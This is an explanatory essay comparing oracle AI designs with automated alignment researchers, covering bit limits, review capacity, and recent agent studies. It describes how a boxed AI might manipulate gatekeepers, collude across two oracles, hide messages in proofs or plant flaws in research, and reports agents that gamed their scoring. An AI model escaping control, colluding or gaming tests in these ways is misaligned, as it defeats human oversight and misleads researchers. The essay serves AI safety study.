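# Output volume of automated alignment researchers versus low-bandwidth oracle designs

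## What oracles and automated alignment researchers are

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers devise training methods, test whether models answer honestly, deliberately train some models to misbehave so they can study the result, and look inside models for signs of what drives their behaviour. The work gets harder as the systems get more capable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute write that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to judge its alignment from indirect evidence.

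Several writers have proposed having AI do part of alignment research, and their proposals differ most in how much the AI may produce. Oracle proposals, mainly from the 2010s, confine a powerful AI to answering questions, and the most cautious versions let it only pick a reply from a short list. AI developers are now pursuing automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that produce code, experimental results and papers, potentially faster than people can read them.

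### Oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". People type a question and read the reply. The builders block every other way for the oracle to affect the world, giving it no machinery to operate and no network connection. A chatbot that only converses is a little like an oracle, but one that can browse the web or run programs on its user's computer is not an oracle.

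A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives two main reasons for wanting an oracle. First, a well-built box closes off the physical routes by which an AI might escape, which is useful even if other routes stay open. Second, builders must give values to any AI that acts freely in the world, and libertarians, communists and religious groups would each choose different ones. They could all agree, however, that a safe oracle should stay in the box and answer accurately. On this argument, a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own.

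If that is right, people might build an oracle before they had solved alignment in general, and could then question it about the rest. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to oracles, and several entrants proposed questions about alignment. One suggested having an oracle predict the best posts on an alignment research forum over some future period, so that researchers could read them before anyone had written them. Another suggested splitting a set of alignment proposals into paragraphs and asking which paragraph most deserved further thought, since it might contain a dangerous hidden assumption.

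In the first of those two entries, the machine writes whole essays, while in the second it gives only a pointer and people do the thinking. A low-bandwidth oracle can only give a pointer, because it must either choose from a small list of approved answers or send a message below a set length. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who worked out this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), suggest a similar use, in which people give the oracle a list of research projects, ask which one is most likely to succeed, and do all the research themselves.

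### Automated alignment researchers

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up research on making AI systems behave as intended. An "agent" here is a language model with tools that let it work through a task in many steps, writing programs, running them and acting on the results.

Jan Leike, then on the alignment team at OpenAI, proposed the automated alignment researcher in its present form in 2022. He described it as a minimum viable product for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. It would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. Leike thought people might be unable to find a complete solution unaided but might be able to build a good enough research assistant. The assistant would not have to be cleverer than the best human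 experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. It would not have to be trustworthy in every respect either, since it could help a great deal with research without access to the open internet. In his view, the field had more promising projects than researchers to take them on, and automation would let an organisation turn computing power into alignment progress.

Like an oracle, Leike's system could be confined, but it would output research in whatever form and at whatever length the work requires. The plan depends on people being able to tell good research from bad, perhaps with AI help.

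OpenAI took up the plan in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed, within four years, to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the target more exactly, reserving the term "alignment MVP" for AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence directly could also do it by building an alignment MVP first.

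The systems of 2026 fall short of Carlsmith's standard but already do recognisable research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed their own ideas on a training problem, ran the experiments, analysed the results, and shared findings and code through a forum. According to Bowkis and colleagues, people at this early stage still choose the targets and broad directions, and decide what the accumulated evidence implies about whether the next AI system is safe.

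### How much an answer can carry

Proposals for low-bandwidth oracles measure output in bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so an answer of yes or no carries at most 1 bit. Each further bit doubles the number of options, so *k* bits select one of 2^*k*. An oracle that picks one answer from a list of 1,024 (2^10) therefore sends 10 bits. Adding "undetermined" to yes and no, as *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests, raises the limit from 1 bit to about 1.6.

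Estimating how much information a research paper contains requires knowing how many bits each character of written English carries. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits. Ordinary English carries far less because so much of it is predictable. For example, the letter after a Q is almost always U. The classic measurement comes from Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess a text letter by letter and recorded how many guesses each letter took. When the guesser could see the preceding hundred letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the distribution of guesses, Shannon calculated that a letter in such a position carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, or roughly one bit.

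The estimate has held up well. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, still give roughly 1 bit per letter, and they find that a modern language model's predictions on several hundred stories are consistent with it. The estimate is less certain for long texts. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran a version of Shannon's guessing game with language models. Their results fall within his bounds at 100 characters, but the figure keeps falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, which suggests that the later pages of a paper carry less information per character than the first. However, Shannon found that people guess scientific writing somewhat less well than ordinary literary prose, so scientific writing should carry more information per character than literary prose does.

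Shannon put the average English word at 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space after it, so a 3,000-word paper has 16,500 characters. At one bit per character the paper carries 16,500 bits, and his two bounds give a range from about 10,000 to about 21,000. A fair round number for the middle of that range is 15,000 bits, though the second digit is not reliable.

| Output | Number of possible outputs | Bits |
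|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | about 1.6 |
| One answer from a list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| A 3,000-word paper in ordinary English | a number some 4,500 digits long | about 15,000 |

One short paper thus carries as much information as 1,500 of the ten-bit answers, not counting the code and data behind it. The 15,000-bit figure is for an author who writes normal English. An AI that could put any of the 27 symbols in any position could fit about 78,000 bits into the same space, although readers would presumably notice that the paper was gibberish.

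A bit count measures how many possible outputs an AI could choose from, which matters a great deal if one fears what the AI might do with that choice. It doesn't measure how much a reader learns, since a page of random letters carries more bits than a page of good prose but teaches the reader nothing. A different measure is needed for how long a person would take to check whether the output is true.

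That measure is review capacity, the amount of research that qualified people can check to a stated standard in a given time. The definition has to include the standard because capacity depends on it. Suppose each of a group's five reviewers can read four papers a week for obvious mistakes, but needs a full week to rerun the analysis in one. The group can review twenty papers a week at the lower standard and five at the higher. If its AI agents finish thirty papers a week, at least ten will go unread, and at least twenty-five won't have their analysis rerun.

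### Manipulation and uncheckable error

People have had two quite different reasons for wanting to limit an AI's output, and discussions often switch between them.

One risk is that an AI confined to text may still use its words to gain power, because its readers can act in the world on its behalf. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats persuasion, which security specialists call social engineering, as the most dangerous tool an oracle has. It cites five games in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He succeeded in three, even though each gatekeeper stood to win $10 by refusing. Five informal games for small stakes prove little about trained staff guarding a real system, but Yudkowsky had only human abilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that it is unclear how easily an oracle could manipulate people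 through its answers. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of the messages it could send would eventually lead to its release. Under that assumption, reducing the number of possible messages is an obvious defence.

The other reason is that an AI's output may be wrong in ways that the people who receive it cannot detect, even when the AI has no hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues base their whole argument on this case, setting aside deliberate sabotage and asking what happens when research agents produce work that looks compelling but contains serious mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent builds a test to find out whether a model is secretly scheming, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the name, and may behave well only because it knows it is being watched. A clean result would then be meaningless,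 and a reviewer who reads the write-up could easily miss why, since few human researchers would make that mistake. Carlsmith also distinguishes AIs that scheme from AIs whose work people merely fail to evaluate, and he discusses the second problem first so that the first does not overshadow it.

The two dangers need different remedies, because an answer's length does not determine whether people can check it. If an AI can answer only yes or no to the question "Is the next model safe to release?", that one bit leaves it almost no room for persuasion. But a bare "yes" gives readers nothing to check, and its shortness does not protect them if they act on it and it is wrong. A long mathematical proof in a formal language may run to many thousands of bits, yet a simple, trusted program can verify it line by line, so people can establish whether it is valid without reading most of it.

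Oracles and automated alignment researchers share an important risk. An AI that wanted power might manipulate people by hiding a flaw in useful work. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns of brilliant technology that contains undetectable "poison pills". An automated alignment researcher with bad aims would have ample opportunity to do this, because its job is to supply work that people will use to build the next AI system.

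Anyone deciding how much research to accept from a machine must ask whether human review limits the work and whether the arguments for narrow channels apply to research at all. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. If it does, output beyond what people can review will produce more papers without giving anyone good reason to believe more, unless machines can do part of the checking. The arguments for narrow channels are mainly about manipulation, and the low-bandwidth design works best when people can write down the acceptable answers in advance. Researchers can sometimes do that, as when they choose among projects they have already listed, but they can hardly do it for a finding that nobody has thought of yet.

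## The case for limiting an AI to short or fixed answers

The case for narrow channels assumes the worst case, that at least one message a powerful AI could send would get it released. Nobody knows which message that is, so people can't reliably filter it out by reading. But they can limit in advance how much the AI can say, and if they allow few enough answers, the dangerous one will probably not be among them.

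### Restricting answers to slow an AI down

*Thinking inside the box* describes the oracle as a narrow approach that still has serious problems, and it reviews methods of controlling one. Its companion, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, recommends limiting the output. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need much longer to manipulate its users than one that can write paragraphs.

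An oracle limited to short answers might still get a message to people eventually, because the answers add up. A hundred three-way replies carry about 158 bits between them. At roughly one bit per character, that is enough for a sentence of nearly thirty words, if someone could decode it. Allowing more detail makes each reply riskier but can reduce the number of replies people need. A probability given to three digits carries about 10 bits, roughly as much as six three-way replies, and may save people from asking six questions. The paper also suggests resetting the oracle after every run, which rules out certain long-term plans. It concedes that an oracle could still influence people through the content of its answers, for instance by pushing human development in a particular direction.

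In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) named the general task the AI confinement problem. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked how to "leakproof" the singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, but claimed only that it might delay the harm while people benefited from the AI.

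### A list that leaves out the dangerous answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted more than delay, so they assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent system. A design that holds against such a system should also hold against a weaker one. They model the oracle as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that chooses actions and collects rewards. After people ask a question, the oracle sends one output. Most outputs end the episode, but one of them, *e*, lets the oracle out of its box and brings the largest possible reward. An intelligent oracle that maximises reward will therefore send *e* whatever the question was.

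The low-bandwidth design prevents the oracle from sending *e*. People draw up a list *L* of allowable answers and make sure that none of them could lead to escape. The oracle would still prefer *e*, but the best it can do is earn the reward for a good answer. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released.

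If people already know the possible answers, as with the companies on a stock exchange, they can inspect each one before putting it on the list. If they want the oracle to give answers nobody has listed, they have to limit length instead. They estimate *K*, the length of the shortest harmful message, and allow every shorter message. They don't have to inspect any messages this way, but safety depends on the estimate, and Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no method for making one. If the shortest harmful message is 12 bits long and people guess 20, the oracle may be free to send it. Cautious people will guess low and end up with far fewer allowed messages than they would like.

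### Rewarding one answer at a time

Restricting an oracle to a list of safe answers is not enough if it can plan across many questions, because it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require episodic reward, which means the oracle is designed to maximize only the reward for its current answer. In each episode, people ask a question, read the answer, act on it and watch what happens. They score the answer at the end of a fixed period, and later events don't affect the reward.

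Their example is a list of companies and the question of whose stock will do best over the next week. If the list has *n* companies and the chosen one finishes in place *r*, the reward is

*R* = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1)

With 1,000 companies, the oracle earns 1 if its pick comes first, about 0.75 if it comes 250th, and 0 if it comes last. People could tell the oracle about this formula, but a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they wanted without being told. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that people could even use the oracle for goals they cannot define in advance but would recognise when they saw them.

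Episodic reward is harder to guarantee than a fixed list of answers, because it depends on what the oracle cares about, which people cannot observe directly. The low-bandwidth design assumes that someone has solved this problem. In the comments on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which announced his prize competition, an entrant posting as evhub warned that designers have little control over whether a trained system cares about the reward for one step or all the reward it will ever get. He added that a system that cared about its copies' rewards might look almost the same in tests as one that cared only about its own.

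### Answers that change the outcome

People act on a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can affect what it predicts. If investors hear which company the oracle has picked, they may bid up the price and make the pick come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke model this effect in a small simulation, where publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 if the oracle forecast 6. The accurate forecast would be 10.5, since the company would then make exactly that (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5). But that forecast would be a poor guide to how the company was doing before it was published.

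To avoid this, they recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer to the list to represent the oracle saying nothing. A question is top answer preserving if the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether the oracle answers or says nothing.

Suppose that, without being named by the oracle, company A would rise 6% in the week, company B 5% and company C 1%. If being named adds half a percentage point, A rises most whichever company the oracle names, so the best answer is still A. But if being named adds ten points, naming C would make it rise 11% and beat the other two. The oracle could then earn the full reward by naming any of the three, and its answer would decide the winner. In the contest's version of the question, the programmer keeps the effect of the answer small by investing discreetly in the chosen company.

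Research projects are harder to score than stocks. If people fund only the project the oracle picks, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out. This comparison can be entirely subjective. In *Contest*, Armstrong applies the idea to a million possible AI safety projects. The oracle names one, people choose another at random, and after a year the oracle gets its reward if they judge that its pick did better.

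Comparing the oracle's pick with one random project gives the oracle, on average, the same incentive as ranking the whole list, but requires funding only two projects instead of a million. If the pick would come 1,000th out of the million, it beats a randomly chosen rival with probability (1,000,000 − 1,000) / (1,000,000 − 1), or 99.9%, which is the same fraction as in the stock formula. This assumes that the judges are consistent and don't favour the oracle's pick because they know whose it is.

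### Splitting an answer between two oracles

A cautious guess at *K* may leave people with a list of answers too short for their question. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust messages of up to 5 bits, enough for 32 answers, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might try to get around this limit by sorting the answers into 32 blocks of 32 and building two oracles. Oracle 1 would give the block and Oracle 2 the position within it, so neither would send more than 5 bits.

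The people reading the two replies still receive a 10-bit message, but they had grounds to trust only 5 bits. Suppose that position 4 in block 17 is a harmful message that would get both oracles released. If people cannot score Oracle 1 until they have the complete answer, Oracle 1's episode is still running when Oracle 2 replies. Oracle 1 can then name block 17, expecting Oracle 2 to name position 4. They can do this without communicating if both are clever enough to see the plan. When people combine the replies, the message gets both oracles released, and they collect far more reward than honest answers would have earned.

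People may instead be able to check whether Oracle 1 has named the right block before they start Oracle 2. In that case, they run Oracle 1, check its answer, reward it and shut it down. Nothing that happens afterwards can benefit Oracle 1, so its best policy is to name the right block. They then do the same with Oracle 2 and combine the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem in this case, but a small risk remains. If the right answer is in block 17 along with the harmful message, Oracle 2 could complete that message without any help. The chance that they share a block is 1 in 32 if only one of the 1,024 messages is harmful and it has no connection with the right answer. The risk rises with the number of harmful messages.

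A single oracle whose reward covers several questions raises the same difficulty as two oracles that wait for a joint score. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes a different arrangement, in which several oracles answer the same question. If the oracles differ and cannot communicate, a lie would succeed only if they all arrived at it independently, so each oracle is a check on the others. Splitting one answer between oracles removes that check.

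This design works best for questions that break into small parts, each of which people can verify before moving on to the next. It requires approved answers, short messages, episodic reward, and the resolution of each answer before the next question. Research may not be able to meet all four conditions.

### What people wanted to ask

The contest gives some idea of how useful such an oracle might be. Armstrong offered $350 for the best low-bandwidth question, and after seeing some early entries he told people to specify how long each episode would last and how they would calculate the outcome. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) lists Wei Dai and an entrant posting as William_S as joint winners.

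William_S wanted the oracle to criticise plans for building an aligned AI. People would first list possible lines of thought about what might be wrong with a plan, such as open questions and ways it could fail. The oracle would pick one, people would draw another at random, and they would spend a set time thinking about both. The oracle would earn its reward if its pick proved more useful than the random one, and a line that exposed a fatal flaw would count as very useful. This fits the design well because people write every answer on the list and the oracle only chooses which one they should consider.

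In Wei Dai's winning entry, the oracle would give a location on Earth and a type of place to search there, such as a basement or a browser history, and people would reward it according to the seriousness of the crime they uncovered. Another entry applied the same method to software, with the oracle giving a location in the code and a type of bug for experts to look for. Someone else proposed giving the oracle descriptions of a million experiments and having it rank them by how much practical knowledge each would yield. A program would choose three at random for people to carry out, and would keep the ranking secret until independent experts had judged the results. People would then see the oracle's top ten, in random order.

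These answers vary a great deal in size, as a count of the possibilities shows.

| Question | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 companies will rise most? | 1,000 | about 10 |
| Which of a million safety projects should we fund? | 1,000,000 | about 20 |
| Where is there evidence of the most serious crime? | about 5 trillion ten-metre squares, times the types of place | over 42 |
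| Which ten of a million experiments would teach us most? | a number 54 digits long | about 178 |

The ranking of experiments cleverly hides from the experts which experiments the oracle favoured, but it has a serious weakness. The oracle's score depends only on three randomly chosen experiments, and the chance that any of its top ten is among them is about 3 in 100,000. The oracle could therefore put any ten experiments at the top with almost no expected loss in score, which would give it 178 bits to use freely.

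Whether 178 bits is too many depends on *K*, which nobody knows. One entrant proposed asking the oracle how few bits it would need to significantly harm humanity if it were malevolent. The entrant reasoned that if the oracle would lie about this, people would probably not want to read any of its answers. But they could not tell whether it had lied unless the harm occurred.

Other entries failed because they required open-ended answers. One person submitted twelve questions, including which direction of work on AI safety is best and which question people should ask in order to create safe AI. None suited a low-bandwidth oracle. Most came without a list of answers, and several allowed answers of up to 100 words. One was a yes-or-no question about whether it is theoretically possible to solve AI safety, but no event within an episode would show whether the oracle was right, so nobody could reward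 it. A question about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, had the same defect. It came with several standard explanations to choose from but no date by which anyone would know the answer.

In *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019), Armstrong wrote that some entrants clearly hadn't understood how these oracles worked, and that every question had to come with an automated way of checking the answer. Requiring automation seems too strict for the low-bandwidth design, because his own example of funding safety projects relies on human judges, as does William_S's winning entry. In both cases, somebody can score the answer by the end of the episode.

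### The danger of longer answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, has no limit on the length of its answers. Its safety comes from having nothing to gain by manipulating readers, since it can earn reward only on the rare occasions when an automatic system scores its answer and nobody sees it.

If that works, there seems to be little reason to accept short answers, but a contestant posting as cousin_it argued in the comments on *Contest* that all high-bandwidth oracles are dangerous and that people should not use them. Suppose a counterfactual oracle predicts events in the coming week, and this is one of the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden. During the week, an AI hostile to human interests takes over the world. It now controls the events the oracle was predicting, so it can give the oracle a perfect score. It might do so only if the oracle's answer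 would have led people, had they read it, to build the hostile AI sooner. The oracle doesn't know in advance whether its answer will stay hidden, so it has a reason to write such an answer every time, and people usually read it.

The problem gets worse if people run many oracles with overlapping prediction periods. A hostile AI that arrives early because of one oracle can make the same bargain with an earlier oracle, and so on back in time. Armstrong called this the "bucket chain" and paid cousin_it $150 for finding it, the largest award outside the two main prizes.

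Wei Dai replied that the hostile AI would have to make a sacrifice in its own world, where the answer stayed hidden, to help itself in a world where people had read the answer. From the AI's point of view, that second world never happened. Decision theorists call this counterfactual mugging and disagree about whether a rational agent would make the sacrifice. Wei Dai also thought high-bandwidth oracles should not be ruled out altogether, since using one might be the best option in some circumstances. The user cousin_it accepted that people could break the chain by suspending the use of oracles for a while whenever an answer stayed hidden, although a hostile AI could still reach back a single step.

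This objection depends on many things going wrong at once, and a hostile AI with an unusual view of decision theory is a weak basis for a general rule. It still gives some support to narrow channels. As cousin_it pointed out, a low-bandwidth oracle has a milder version of the same problem. If asked to choose from a list of actions, it might avoid the one that would stop a hostile AI from arising. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, though, it could not write out instructions for building a hostile AI.

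A simpler argument for short answers is that longer ones leave more room for hidden messages. An entrant suggested having an oracle prove mathematical theorems in a formal language, assuming that a formally correct proof could not contain a hidden message. A commenter disagreed, saying it was easy to hide one by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps, which readers would struggle to tell from the necessary ones. A program could confirm that every line follows from the lines before it without detecting the message. Another participant proposed accepting only the shortest possible proof, which would leave the oracle much less choice about what to write. The oracle would then also have to prove to a simple checking program that no shorter proof existed.

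### What the limits cost

Armstrong acknowledged in *Contest* that both designs restrict how people can use an oracle. They cannot ask it whatever they like or have a long discussion with it to clarify terms. They have to put each question into a form the oracle can answer and be scored on. For a low-bandwidth oracle, that means writing the list of possible answers, choosing a deadline and deciding how to judge the result. He still thought people could get a surprising amount of good work out of these designs.

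In the example of the million safety projects, people wait a year for about 20 bits. At that rate, a single oracle would take 750 years to send as many bits as a 3,000-word paper contains. This comparison is a little unfair to the oracle, because those 20 bits could identify the best project out of a million, and knowing that may be worth more than most papers. But people would still have to carry out the project themselves, so how much research they did would depend on how many researchers they had.

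## The case for producing research in volume and testing it

If alignment needs more research than people have time to do, machines will have to do some of it. The case for letting machines produce research in volume depends on whether people can test the results with much less work than it would take to produce them.

### Too much work and too little time

Carlsmith worries most about a future in which AI systems help build ever more capable AI systems while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human researchers. Unless little safety work turns out to be needed, those researchers will probably run out of time. Automated safety researchers could keep up because they would be faster and more numerous.

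Alignment might be solved without automating the research. The problem may be easy, or very capable AI may take so long to arrive that people can solve it at their own pace. Countries could agree to a long pause. Scientists might also use AI to develop whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running human minds on computers, and have the emulated researchers do the work quickly. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on any of these. He still sees a need to slow down, even with automation, because rushing through a huge amount of automated research while AI capabilities rise rapidly would be extremely dangerous.

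This explains why people might want automated alignment research, but research that nobody can judge would not save them any time.

### Judging research and producing it

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that evaluating work is generally easier than generating it, including in alignment research. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. A large class of computational problems have solutions that are quick to check but, most computer scientists believe, not quick to find.

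His most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes only 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. If machines did all the writing, people could review more than 80 times as many papers with the same total effort. The reviews are also informative. Separate committees judging the same papers made the same decision 77% of the time.

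That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most of them. If they accepted a quarter and agreed 77% of the time, each would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers agreed more often on the conference's highest-rated papers, with 94% agreement on accepting them. Even perfect agreement would not prove that reviewers were right, as they might all miss the same error.

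Leike lists exceptions to his principle. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot judge quality without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. He also warns that work may be much harder to judge if its author is trying to deceive the reviewer. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If the reviewer cannot safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

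He still thinks the principle holds well enough. He argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, alignment would be in trouble even without AI, because a person who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked.

### When people cannot tell who is right

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks alignment already has that problem. In an interview that Carlsmith quotes, he says that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, have spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He says that both men are honest and that people still can't tell which of them is right. He doubts that the same people could verify alignment research from AI systems, which he compares to aliens who may be lying.

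Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt Leike's argument. People who judge a colleague's research also know something about the colleague, such as whether he is honestly trying to do good work. That knowledge makes up for some of the flaws they would miss in the research. They may have no such evidence about an AI, so being able to judge human research doesn't guarantee that they can judge an AI's.

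Producing more research does not help if the test is unreliable. Suppose only a tenth of the proposals that reviewers approve are sound. If an AI writes a thousand times as many proposals and reviewers approve them at the same rate, nine-tenths of the approved proposals will still be unsound. That share could grow if developers train the AI on the reviewers' approval, because the training would reward whatever persuades them. Leike accepts that optimising any measure of research quality too hard will eventually produce work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, though he thinks some measures will still be useful for a while.

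### Three ways of judging research

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about ideas that nobody can yet test. Carlsmith thinks people are much better at judging other kinds of alignment research, and he sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

He calls the easiest kind "number go up", where people have a clear numerical measure and check whether it has improved. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this, as is some alignment research, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks.

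In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data, and what that explanation predicts. These questions are fuzzy, but people have a good record of answering them in fields like physics and biology, because new experiments keep exposing wrong answers. Carlsmith also counts mathematics as normal science, since people are good at checking proofs. Much alignment research is normal science, such as experiments on whether a model pretends to share its trainers' goals. Researchers can run these experiments at computer speed, and they have far better access to the model than a neuroscientist has to a brain.

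"Conceptual research" is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical examples, and people disagree about them for a very long time. In alignment, it includes identifying new ways AI could become dangerous and writing the overall argument that a system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science in this sense because people could test its predictions.

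Carlsmith therefore proposes to automate experimental alignment research first and use a great deal of it to find better ways to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how much the AI helps people find them.

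This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that people cannot judge any alignment research. The plan works only if people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances, and Carlsmith is only cautiously optimistic that they can. He accepts that deciding whether such a system is safe is partly a conceptual question, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement. Errors are also more serious here than in most research. If a mistake in work on AI capabilities wastes a training run, people can repeat the run, but they may have no chance to correct a mistake in the argument that a powerful AI is safe.

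### A test with a single score

Anthropic's April 2026 study tried the approach on a "number go up" problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is how to get the best out of a strong model when only a weaker one can teach it. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

The study measured success as the "performance gap recovered". If the weak teacher scores *w* on a task, the strong model scores *c* when trained on the correct answers, and the strong model scores *s* after learning from the weak teacher, then

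*performance gap recovered* = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the strong model would have scored 80% by learning from the correct answers, a result of 0.23 would mean it scored 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97. They cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents worked far more hours than the researchers, who would have worked 112 hours between them at eight hours a day. A server also scored each of the agents' ideas, so they could keep trying until something worked on that dataset.

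The results on new datasets are therefore more informative. The agents found their methods on chat tasks, and Anthropic applied the best two to mathematics and coding. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't prove that the agents' methods fail on large models. But Anthropic concludes that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they are given, and recommends letting them test on several.

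Sceptics often say that AI systems lack "research taste", a feel for which ideas are likely to work. Anthropic suggests that volume might compensate, because agents that can run many cheap experiments may stumble on what a person with good taste would have chosen. Anthropic therefore thinks evaluation could become the bottleneck. But more attempts helped less when the agents tried similar things. Without suggested starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the researchers. Giving each agent a different vague suggestion was enough to vary their ideas, but a fixed workflow badly hurt their progress.

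Some of the agents' ideas were ways of cheating. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Asked to predict whether code was correct, an agent ran the code and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, which would have raised the score without solving the problem.

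### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger study, done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten common kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. They chose problems with existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring method) so that success would not depend on a person's opinion of the research.

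For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a new one and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. It then received a score, shared the result with the other agents and tried again. Altogether the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results, which penalises unevenness. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%, and a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

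| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Hours until agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | states what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | obeys a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
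| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | no human ideas |
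| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

The percentages for the best methods are probably too high, because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average, by luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran further tests to check that the improvements were real.

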